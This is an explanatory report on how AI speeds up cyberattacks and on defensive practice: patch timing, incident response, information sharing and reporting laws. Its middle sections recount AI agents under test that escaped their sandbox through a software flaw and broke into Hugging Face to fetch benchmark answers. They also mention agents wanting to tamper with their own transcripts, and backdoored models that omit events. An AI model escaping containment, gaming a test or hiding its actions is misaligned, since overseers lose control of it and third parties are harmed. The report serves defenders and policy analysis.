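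Exposed users are harmed only if someone thinks the attack is worth building and they open a malicious page. The calculation assumes that every fix is ready for the next release. If a fix needs another week of testing, users stay exposed for another week.

### Keeping fixes private

If the maintainers keep a fix private until they release it, the attacker can't start working from it until then, so the time between releases no longer adds to users' exposure. With weekly releases, a user who installs after one day would be exposed for at most half a day, instead of 6 to 7.5 days. No other measure does as much for people who update promptly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private, and Mozilla already does so in part. According to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, Mozilla holds back regression tests until the fix is out. These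 tests check that an old flaw hasn't returned, and they can reveal how to trigger it. Mozilla also restricts access to its reports of security bugs until most users have updated.

Describing fixes vaguely while publishing their code no longer gives much protection, because GLM-5.3 identified the important ones anyway. Attackers also watch for fixes. KIberblick mentions that a maintainer of the programming language OCaml proposed a security fix and somebody scanned it within ten minutes.

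Private fixes conflict with the way open-source projects work. Outside programmers review changes and test early versions because they can see the code, and a fix that only a few people have seen is more likely to contain a mistake. *Rapid releases and security* (2011) objected that hiding fixes would violate the spirit and letter of some open-source licences. It also argued that hiding them wouldn't work, because attackers already compared old and new versions of Microsoft's programs without the source. The licence problem is smaller if the project publishes the source with the finished release. But a public test version is also a release, so a project may have to choose between testing a fix widely and keeping it secret.

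The objection about secrecy still holds after the release. Mythos Preview's results on Windows show that a model can work from the compiled program. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do this, but its researchers expect the threat to grow. Private fixes therefore mainly protect people who update quickly, and someone who waits 30 days is still exposed for at least four weeks.

### Shipping and installing faster

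The 2011 post proposed that Mozilla shorten the wait instead. At the time, a fix normally took 12 to 18 weeks to reach users. Mozilla has since cut that to a week or two for many fixes, but Firefox still needs several days of testing before a release, as Antipov notes. A faulty security update can also make users less willing to install the next one, a risk Mozilla described years ago after it had to rush out corrections to six updates.

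AI-written patches need the same testing. Researchers tested such patches for six known flaws and found that many failed, changed how the program behaved or introduced new flaws, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated security patches fall short of actually solving all the problems*.

Automatic updates shorten the delay in installing fixes, and they are the best protection for most people because they require no attention. Mozilla can reach users very quickly when it doesn't need to replace the program. On 17 October 2026, it learned that somebody had compromised the keys behind certificates that browsers use to verify websites. Within three hours, it had sent all Firefox users with standard settings a block that required no update or restart, according to a Mozilla post that Mozilla Nederland (2026) republished. This worked because Firefox regularly fetches a list of certificates to reject.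 But most flaws are mistakes in the program, and fixing them usually means installing a new version and restarting.

Companies often turn off automatic updates because their staff need to test whether an update breaks anything and many updates require shutting a system down, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that an attacker built an exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and used it against government customers. Most organisations wouldn't have approved the patch by then. A company could reasonably let browsers update themselves and keep slower approval for systems where a faulty update might stop a factory or a hospital ward.

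### Layered protections and paid maintainers

Firefox separates the part that displays web pages from the rest of the computer, so an attacker generally needs one flaw to take over that part and another to get out of it. Mozilla plans to schedule fixes for different layers at different times, so that the public code gives hints about only one of these flaws. Thomas explains in *pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that an attacker would then have to find the other flaw with fewer clues. Mozilla hasn't announced a starting date.

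This wouldn't necessarily have stopped GLM-5.3, which found the second flaw without a published fix. Staggering works only if the remaining flaws are hard to find, so Mozilla also needs to keep searching for them with the strongest models it can get. It has used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since February and has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Some of those fixes may help attackers. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit flaws that stronger models found first. Early access to a closed model can therefore put users at risk if the resulting fixes become public before they ship, because attackers could use a weaker open-weight model to exploit the flaws.

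None of this helps a project that has nobody to write the fix. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from seven AI and technology organisations to help maintainers deal with the reports. Divided among the 4,866 flaws outstanding in Anthropic's ledger, the money would come to about $2,600 each, and maintainers also get reports from many other sources. The Atlantic Council welcomes the money but wants AI companies to give maintainers continuing support and to show restraint in using open-source projects as test subjects. Mozilla's record in April suggests that paid staff can clear a large backlog, though its engineers know their own code and had early access to a strong model. Paying people to maintain neglected libraries is probably a better use of the next million dollars than more scanning, because scanners already find flaws much faster than maintainers fix them.

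### Devices that get fixes late or never

The researchers at Epoch AI worry most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. A fix may have to pass from the original project to a chip maker, then to the company that sells the device and sometimes to a phone network, and each tests it. The source code can be public the whole time. If the update takes 90 days to arrive and attackers need two days to build an exploit, the owner is exposed for at least 88 days, however quickly the original project fixed the flaw.

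Other devices stop getting updates altogether. Firefox 159 doesn't run on Windows 8.1 or older, or on macOS 10.14 or older. Tamindir reports that Mozilla offers those users an old version, which it will keep patching until March 2027. After that, whenever Mozilla fixes code that the old version shares with the current one, attackers could use the fix to work out how to break into those users' computers, and the users will have no update to install.

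The owner of such a device can replace it or disconnect it from the internet. A server's owner may have a third option, virtual patching, in which a filter in front of the server blocks requests that look like a known attack. A discussion on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) includes virtual patching among proposals for protecting open-source software from fast attacks. The filter can give a hospital time to test an update to its website, but home routers usually don't have one.

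## Detecting, investigating and recovering from attacks

When a security fix arrives late or not at all, some attackers will get in. The victim then has to notice the intrusion, stop it from spreading and get its systems working again. Security teams call this incident response and usually divide it into six stages. The table applies them to a hospital where an attacker got in through the software that opens scanned images.

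| Stage | What the hospital does | What AI changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Keeps logs and backups, decides who may shut systems down, and rehearses | Staff have less time to improvise, so they need to settle more in advance |
| Detection | Notices that the image server is contacting machines it never normally contacts | Models can sort far more alerts than people can, but they raise false alarms |
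| Containment | Disconnects the server and blocks the stolen accounts | Attackers can spread within minutes, so software may have to do some of the disconnecting |
| Removal | Deletes the attacker's programs, closes the flaw and replaces stolen passwords | Models can search the logs for every machine and password the attacker touched |
| Recovery | Rebuilds the machines and restores data from backups | Very little, since copying and checking the data still takes time |
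| Review | Works out what happened and changes its defences | Models can reconstruct a long attack quickly, but people have to check the result |

The stages overlap. The hospital has to find out how far the attacker got before it can finish removing them, because an attacker who loses one machine but still controls another can come back.

### Less time to react

After breaking in, attackers usually look around the network before moving to other machines. They used to do this slowly and by hand, which gave defenders time to catch up. Matt Bromiley, an incident responder and instructor at the training company SANS, described a faster case in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). The attacker got in through a malicious software package and was moving between machines within minutes. Bromiley suspected that AI had written the attacker's scripts, because they were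 neatly commented and changed quickly, but he had no proof.

If an attacker needs ten minutes and the person on call needs thirty to reach a computer, software has to respond first. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute affiliated with China's industry ministry, recommends isolating suspicious machines automatically, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. But in a hospital, a false alarm could disconnect equipment that patients depend on.

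False alarms are common because real attacks are rare. Suppose the hospital's systems produce 10,000 alerts a day, and five of them come from a real attack. A model that catches all five and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest will leave staff with about 105 alerts to check, about 100 of them false. That is far fewer than 10,000, but the model isn't accurate enough to be allowed to shut down a ward.

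SANS surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026, and 63 per cent reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. Two thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said this had happened more than twenty times. According to Bromiley, practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. A sensible compromise is to automate steps that are easy to undo, such as blocking one account or isolating one laptop, and leave the rest to people.

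### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run entirely by AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were or which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack.

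OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to exploit real software flaws. To measure their full hacking ability, it had reduced their refusals and run them without the usual filters. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through a program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them.

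Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a technical reconstruction of the attack. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents first took over a code-testing environment outside OpenAI and used it as a base. According to Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, a customer of the cloud company Modal had left that environment publicly accessible.

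From there the agents attacked Hugging Face's system for processing uploaded datasets. One malicious dataset made the system return files from its host machine, including passwords and access tokens. Another method let the agents run their own code on the machine. They collected more credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days inside.

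Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Zhou Hongwei, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, said that a human hacker might give up after several hundred failures, whereas an agent can keep going. Each failure also leaves traces that a defender can detect. The security company Elastic says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour in this attack, such as collecting credentials and moving between clusters. However, Elastic sells those rules, and it matched them to the attack only after Hugging Face published the details.

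Hugging Face detected the attack with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The system flagged the break-in because several signals fitted together, though none was decisive alone. Staff cut off the intruder's network access, closed the two routes in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and told the police. Afterwards the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

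The staff then had to work out what the attacking agents had done. At 30 seconds for each of 17,600 actions, a person would need about 147 hours, or more than 18 working days, to read the log once. Hugging Face instead had AI agents read the log, put together a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

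Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Hugging Face first tried closed models for this work, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the logs and the credentials in them inside the company. The model helped decipher most of the commands that the intruder had split up and encrypted.

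The full investigation still took much longer than a few hours. Hugging Face published its reconstruction on 27 July, two weeks after the last recorded action. The reconstruction also depended on logs that staff recovered from the attackers' outside base, which most victims would be unable to get.

The damage was small. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to contain benchmark challenges and solutions, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July. It had found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which Hugging Face had already done.

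### What the case is evidence for

GLM-5.2 probably made the investigation faster, but there is less support for headlines that credited it with stopping the attack. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the model helped the company analyse the attack and contain it "very quickly". But ChinaTalk reports that the writer Dwarkesh Patel read OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, and found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. A faster investigation still helps with removing an intruder, since a company can't be sure it has replaced every stolen password until it knows which ones the intruder saw.

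The case therefore supports using open-weight models for defence, at least for analysing logs. But it's a single case, from a company with plenty of AI hardware and expertise. It also doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better at this work than a closed model, because the closed models refused to do it.

The attack on Hugging Face is a poor test of whether defenders are prepared for an attack with an open-weight model, because the attackers were closed models. Some of what Hugging Face did would work against either kind. Its staff detected and removed the intruder without knowing which model they were facing, and a stolen password needs replacing no matter who stole it. But OpenAI could deactivate the research prototype, restrict access to it and help Hugging Face reconstruct events, whereas no company could have shut down a model that a criminal had downloaded.

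The agents also had an unusually narrow aim, which was to get the answers to a test. They did not delete data, lock machines or demand money. Hugging Face had to rebuild some machines, but it did not have to restore a business from backups while its customers waited. The case therefore provides little evidence about recovery, which is often the most expensive part of an attack.

Attacks on South Korean banks were closer to the threat that open-weight models pose. Within a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are evidence that such attacks can succeed against large organisations, which presumably had security staff and response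 plans.

### When safeguards block the defender

Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it gave the providers its feedback. A filter that let through every request containing attack commands would help many people besides incident responders, including attackers. Hugging Face recommended having a capable model tested and ready to run before an incident.

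The main reply is that providers can verify responders and refuse fewer of their requests. OpenAI did this after the attack when it admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. A verified responder could use a stronger model without buying hardware.

Verified access works best if the company arranges it before an attack, because during one the provider may not be able to tell whether a request comes from the security team or from an intruder using one of the team's accounts. Once approved, the company still has to work out what data it may send. Attack logs often contain working passwords and customers' details, and removing them takes time and can destroy evidence.

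Hugging Face didn't know that the attack it was investigating came from OpenAI's models. It had no reason to distrust OpenAI's help afterwards, but a victim may not want to depend on the company whose model attacked it. A large firm can reasonably have both a verified account and a model of its own. The verified account gives it the strongest available analysis, and its own model keeps working if the provider refuses to help, goes offline or can't be shown the data.

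### Checking a downloaded model before relying on it

Before a company uses a downloaded model in an emergency, it needs to check whether the files are safe to open, whether the model can do the job, and whether somebody has trained it to misbehave.

Some file formats for AI models can run code as soon as someone opens them, so a malicious file can take over the machine before the model even runs. The intrusion at Hugging Face started similarly, with a dataset. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the delivery company DoorDash accepts only secure formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a value that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that the company has the same file the developer published, but not that the developer trained the model honestly.

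The best way for a security team to test a model's ability is to give it the logs from an attack the team has already investigated, then count what the model misses and what it invents. Suppose an intruder accessed 20 passwords and the model lists 22, of which 18 are correct. The four wrong entries create a little extra work, because the team replaces those passwords unnecessarily. The two missed passwords are worse, because they could let the intruder back in. A team that knows in advance that the model misses passwords can decide to replace every password on an affected machine, whatever the model reports.

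Hidden misbehaviour is much harder to find. Someone could train a model to analyse logs correctly but leave a certain internet address out of its reports. The model would pass ordinary tests, because testers would have no reason to try that address. They can find such a trigger by luck or by examining the model's internal workings, but no current method can prove that a large model has none.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It found that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect, wherever it was made.

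Uren is right that the argument isn't specific to Chinese models. The Chinese government could pressure a developer, which is a reason for extra caution but not evidence of a hidden flaw. No such flaw is known, but that is only mildly reassuring because a well-hidden one would not have been found. DoorDash treats everything the model produces as untrusted, which works whoever is right.

Precautions are fairly easy to take when a model is used for log analysis. The team can run the model on a machine without internet access, give it a copy of the logs, and have people check its main conclusions against the originals. It can also run a second model from a different developer and look at where their findings differ. These precautions are worth taking even with a trustworthy model, because an attacker can put instructions in a log for the model to ignore certain events.

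Logs can also be misleading. METR found that at least a fifth of OpenAI's agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts to hide what they had done, according to ChinaTalk. A company should therefore copy its logs to a separate system as it records them, so that an intruder who takes over a machine can't alter the only record of what happened on it.

The congressional report makes a stronger point when it recommends finding out which models are running. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. For example, Anysphere based the coding model in its Cursor product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If researchers discover a hidden flaw in a popular model, a hospital can't remove that model unless it knows which of its products contain it. A list of models and suppliers is therefore useful to a hospital regardless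 of its views on China.

According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report compares the models with Huawei's network equipment and warns that removing them later would take years and cost billions. It also recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Under such a ban, a power company could not do what Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that judging models by nationality would hide how useful a Chinese one was in this case. The committees themselves found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance companies want, and they recommend building one. Until one exists, a ban should at least exempt isolated machines that responders use for analysis, or come with verified access to closed models.

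### What readiness takes

For many organisations, a model isn't the most important part of being ready. The table lists what a large and a small firm could each have in place.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and hardware | A tested open-weight model on owned or rented machines, separate from the main network, plus a verified account with a closed provider | A security provider that has these |
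| Rehearsals | Full exercises with technical staff and managers, some of them at weekends | An afternoon spent talking through an attack, with phone numbers on paper |
| Backups | Several generations of copies, some offline, and a timed test of a full restoration | At least one offline copy, and practice in restoring the most important files |
| Outside help | A contract with forensic specialists for work its own staff can't do | A contract with a response firm, and instructions for the hours before it arrives |

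A large firm can afford the hardware to run GLM-5.2. The model's roughly 750 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, or about 375 when compressed to half a byte each. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for firms without such machines, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers. Together these have 512 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed version would fit.

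A model that fits into memory can still be slow. Suppose the logs of an attack come to 10 million tokens. A system that reads 500 tokens a second would finish in under 6 hours, while one that reads 50 would need more than two days. On slow hardware, the firm would lose most of the time that Hugging Face saved. Renting faster machines is often cheaper than buying them for a rare emergency, but the firm needs to set up the account beforehand and store the password where an intruder can't reach it.

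A firm with 20 employees should probably not buy any of this. It has nobody to test the model or check its conclusions, and the money would do more good spent on backups and a monitoring service, which can use one vetted model for hundreds of customers.

Recovery time depends on how quickly backups can be restored. If a hospital has 40 terabytes of data and can restore one terabyte an hour, a full restoration takes 40 hours, even if an AI model analyses the whole attack within a few hours. If the hospital decides in advance to start with the 2 terabytes that hold current patients' records, doctors can have those back in two hours. The hospital also needs older backups, because when an intruder has been in its systems for three weeks, last night's backup may contain the intruder's programs as well as the hospital's data.

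At least one backup has to be offline or locked against changes, because an attacker with an administrator's password can delete any backup that the administrator can. Rehearsing a recovery reveals problems that a written plan doesn't, for example that the only person who knows how to restore the records system is on holiday, or that the emergency phone list is on a server the attacker has locked.

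### Responders under strain in autumn 2026

Small firms depend on outside incident responders, who were in short supply in October 2026. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. In the Reuters survey carried in the article, most of the 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms reported sharp increases in break-ins that month, which the industry calls "Black October".

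| Company | Reported change in October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than twice its average number of incidents for 2026 |
| Kroll | 72 per cent more incidents than a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | 60 per cent more than a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27 per cent more than a year earlier |
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls for response teams from regular customers |

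These figures are not directly comparable because some companies counted attacks and others counted calls, some of which may have been false alarms. Companies that sell security services also benefit when people think attacks are rising. But turning away paying customers costs a company money, so Sygnia's account is better evidence of a shortage than a count of attacks. The survey doesn't establish how many of the attackers used open-weight models. Experts told Reuters that freely available tools for running AI agents had made hackers much more effective.

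A moderate rise in attacks can overwhelm responders because they have little spare capacity. Suppose a response firm can handle 20 incidents a month and normally gets 16. It can absorb a 25 per cent rise, but a 50 per cent rise would bring 24 incidents and force it to turn away four, or one victim in six. It can't quickly hire more responders, either. In a global survey of 1,800 people by the professional association ISACA, 47 per cent named incident response as the largest skills gap among recent graduates, according to Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink*.

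The same survey found that 55 per cent of respondents considered their security teams at least somewhat underfunded, and 52 per cent complained of unrealistic expectations or too much work. ITPro's *Rising threats and under-resourcing for cybersecurity is taking a toll* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of European respondents said their teams were understaffed and 37 per cent used AI to automate detection and response. The spread of AI tools has evidently not ended the staff shortage.

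A contract for emergency help is less useful when many customers need help in the same week. Before signing one, a small firm should ask how many other customers share the same team and how quickly that team must respond. The firm should also be able to manage alone for the first day or two, so it needs to know how to disconnect machines without erasing evidence and how to restore its most important data. Response firms could help more victims if AI cut their log analysis from days to hours, as it did at Hugging Face, but their staff would still have to check the results and help rebuild the machines.

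## How defenders share warnings, work and costs

A hospital that can't find a response firm is better off if an earlier victim has told it how the attacker gets in. But the earlier victim gains little from telling anyone. Its own systems are already damaged, and sharing details takes staff time and may attract lawsuits and bad press.

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. A warning or a repair to shared software is close to a public good. A hospital's own backups mostly protect that hospital, so they are not a public good, and the hospital has a good reason to pay for them.

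Suppose 500 hospitals use the same software library to open scanned images, and a flaw in it will cost each of them $1,000 on average. Finding and repairing the flaw costs $50,000. The repair would save the hospitals a total of $500,000, ten times what it costs, but no single hospital would spend $50,000 to avoid losing $1,000. Each would rather wait for another to pay, so the flaw may remain unless the hospitals share the cost or somebody else pays.

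### What people share, and with whom

| Channel | What people share | Who receives it | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinated disclosure | An unrepaired flaw and how to reproduce it | The maintainers, and later the public | The public usually learns within 90 days |
| Sector information-sharing centre | Signs of an attack, such as internet addresses and malicious files | Members in one industry | Seconds between machines, days if people write a report |
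| National response team | Warnings, advice and lists of flaws that attackers are using | Operators of important systems, and often the public | Hours to weeks |
| Alerts between AI developers | Ways around safeguards, threats to models and dangerous capabilities | Six companies | Continuously, with no stated deadline |

Many industries have an information-sharing centre, such as Health-ISAC for hospitals. A member might report that an intruder's program contacts a certain internet address. The centre removes the victim's name and passes the address to other members so they can block it.

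Victims often want to limit who sees such a report. Many centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red restricts a warning to the people in the conversation, amber to their organisations and clients, and green to the wider community, while clear lets anyone read it. A strict label encourages victims to share more and sooner, but it can keep the warning from a clinic that isn't a member of the centre.

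National response teams, such as CISA in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in the United Kingdom, can combine reports from several industries and notice, for example, that the same attacker broke into a bank and a hospital. They also have access to secret intelligence, though they may need time to remove anything that would reveal its source before sharing it.

AI developers have a newer arrangement, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The industry body's member firms signed the agreement in March 2025. Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information on flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use this information only for safety and security, such as improving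 a filter or testing a model.

The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures or examples. The six companies do not include Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose open-weight models are among the most capable. A warning about a new way around safeguards also mainly helps companies that run models as a service, because they can still correct those models.

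### What governments and companies did in 2026

On 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint call to action. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warns that AI will transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It urges leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, replace unsupported equipment, control who has access and rehearse for break-ins.

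The agencies say that these measures aren't new. The statement offers no money, sets no deadline and creates no new body. It may help a security manager persuade a board to spend more, but a clinic without one gets very little from it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads it as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from criminals and have to improve everyone's security instead.

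Three days later, 19 founding organisations launched Akrites, a project run by the Linux Foundation (2026) to repair open-source software. The founders include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, JPMorganChase and Vodafone. Akrites addresses the public-good problem directly by having its members share the cost of repairs that everybody can use. It provides a single response team and disclosure process, so that maintainers don't get separate reports of the same flaw from many companies. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to maintain it as a last resort.

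The founders committed engineers and money, but the announcement gives no amounts. Seed funding comes from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund. According to ITOps Times, Alpha-Omega also helps manage the $12.5 million that AI and technology companies gave for open-source security in March. The Linux Foundation reports that Amazon's cloud business contributed $2.5 million of that.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip company NVIDIA announced in July, focuses more on tools. It began with more than 35 members, but StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

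Alliance members have released software that defenders can use. Capital One published VulnHunter, which looks for flaws in code, and Cisco released two small models that help locate known flaws. Uber published parts of a system that monitors more than 200,000 AI agent sessions a day within the company. However, some of the tools NVIDIA lists, including Microsoft's PyRIT, are older than the alliance, so it is hard to tell what the alliance has added. The number of tools released is also weak evidence of how many attacks they have stopped.

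The alliance also has a political aim. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and to avoid blanket restrictions on them. NVIDIA would benefit commercially if they did, because it sells the chips people need to run such models.

The alliance's main proposal for sharing warnings is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots report mistakes confidentially. SAFE would collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that repeatedly fail, and publish tests and detection rules.

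Under the draft, members would have 72 hours to notify customers and four business days to send SAFE a first confidential report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that a preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. Members would have to report an incident even if they believed it was happening in a simulation, which apparently refers to cases like the intrusion at Hugging Face. SAFE was still a request for comments when the alliance announced it in August.

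On 9 November, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to set up rapid alert systems, share information on serious incidents and publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), sets no deadlines or budget. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help.

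The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The Canadian page says the declaration is open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra countries. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce it.

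In the Paris Call, developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models. But their promise to be able to shut down models covers only those "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy.

| Initiative | Members | Money in the founding text | Work delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five Eyes call | Agencies of five countries | None | Advice to organisations |
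| Akrites | 19 founding organisations | Seed funding, amount not stated | A shared response team and disclosure process, announced at launch |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120 organisations by August | None | Free tools, some older than the alliance, and the SAFE draft |
| Paris Call | Six to nine countries and nine or ten companies, depending on the list | None | A declaration |

### Who has to report incidents

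The initiatives above are voluntary, but some laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, applies to the organisations that suffer an attack.

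| Rule | Who has to report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
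| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health and energy | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

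The intrusion at Hugging Face didn't hurt anybody or cause close to $1 billion in damage, so at most it would fall into the fourth category. Lawyers could argue about whether it does, because the models escaped during a test of their hacking ability. The SAFE draft is much broader, since it also covers near misses.

Developers' reports in California go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain them through records requests, and the versions legislators receive may leave out trade secrets. The office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). A hospital therefore can't rely on these reports for a timely warning. It is also unclear what consequences the reports will have, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

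The Frontier Model Forum warns against overly broad reporting duties, because officials could miss serious cases among many trivial ones. It also says that companies will share less with each other if doing so triggers a duty to report to the government. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping such duties narrow, since they would have to comply with them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that if no law requires a developer to tell the government that its next model has dangerous biological abilities, its executives may keep quiet for fear of a ban, leaving defenders less time to prepare.

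US airlines must report accidents to investigators, while pilots can report lesser mistakes to NASA, which cannot take away their licences. A similar division could work for AI, with a short list of incidents that companies must report and a confidential channel for the rest.

### Attacks the developer never sees

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it on a rented machine to break into a hospital. The model's developer has no record of this. Under SB 53, the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, which may never happen. The EU code has the same weakness, because its deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

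SB 53 would probably not cover this attack even if the developer knew about it. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a criminal is directing it. One of the law's four kinds of incident is unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but open-weight licences usually allow modification.

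Many open-weight models may also be too small for the law. Training a model takes roughly:

operations = 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so its training would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 only after about 420 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 420 trillion estimate leaves out some later training that SB 53 counts, but GLM-5.2 is probably still well below the threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but doesn't require it. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which GLM-5.2 would reach at about 42 trillion tokens.

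Other people are better placed to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident. SB 53 also lets members of the public report, but the state must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public.

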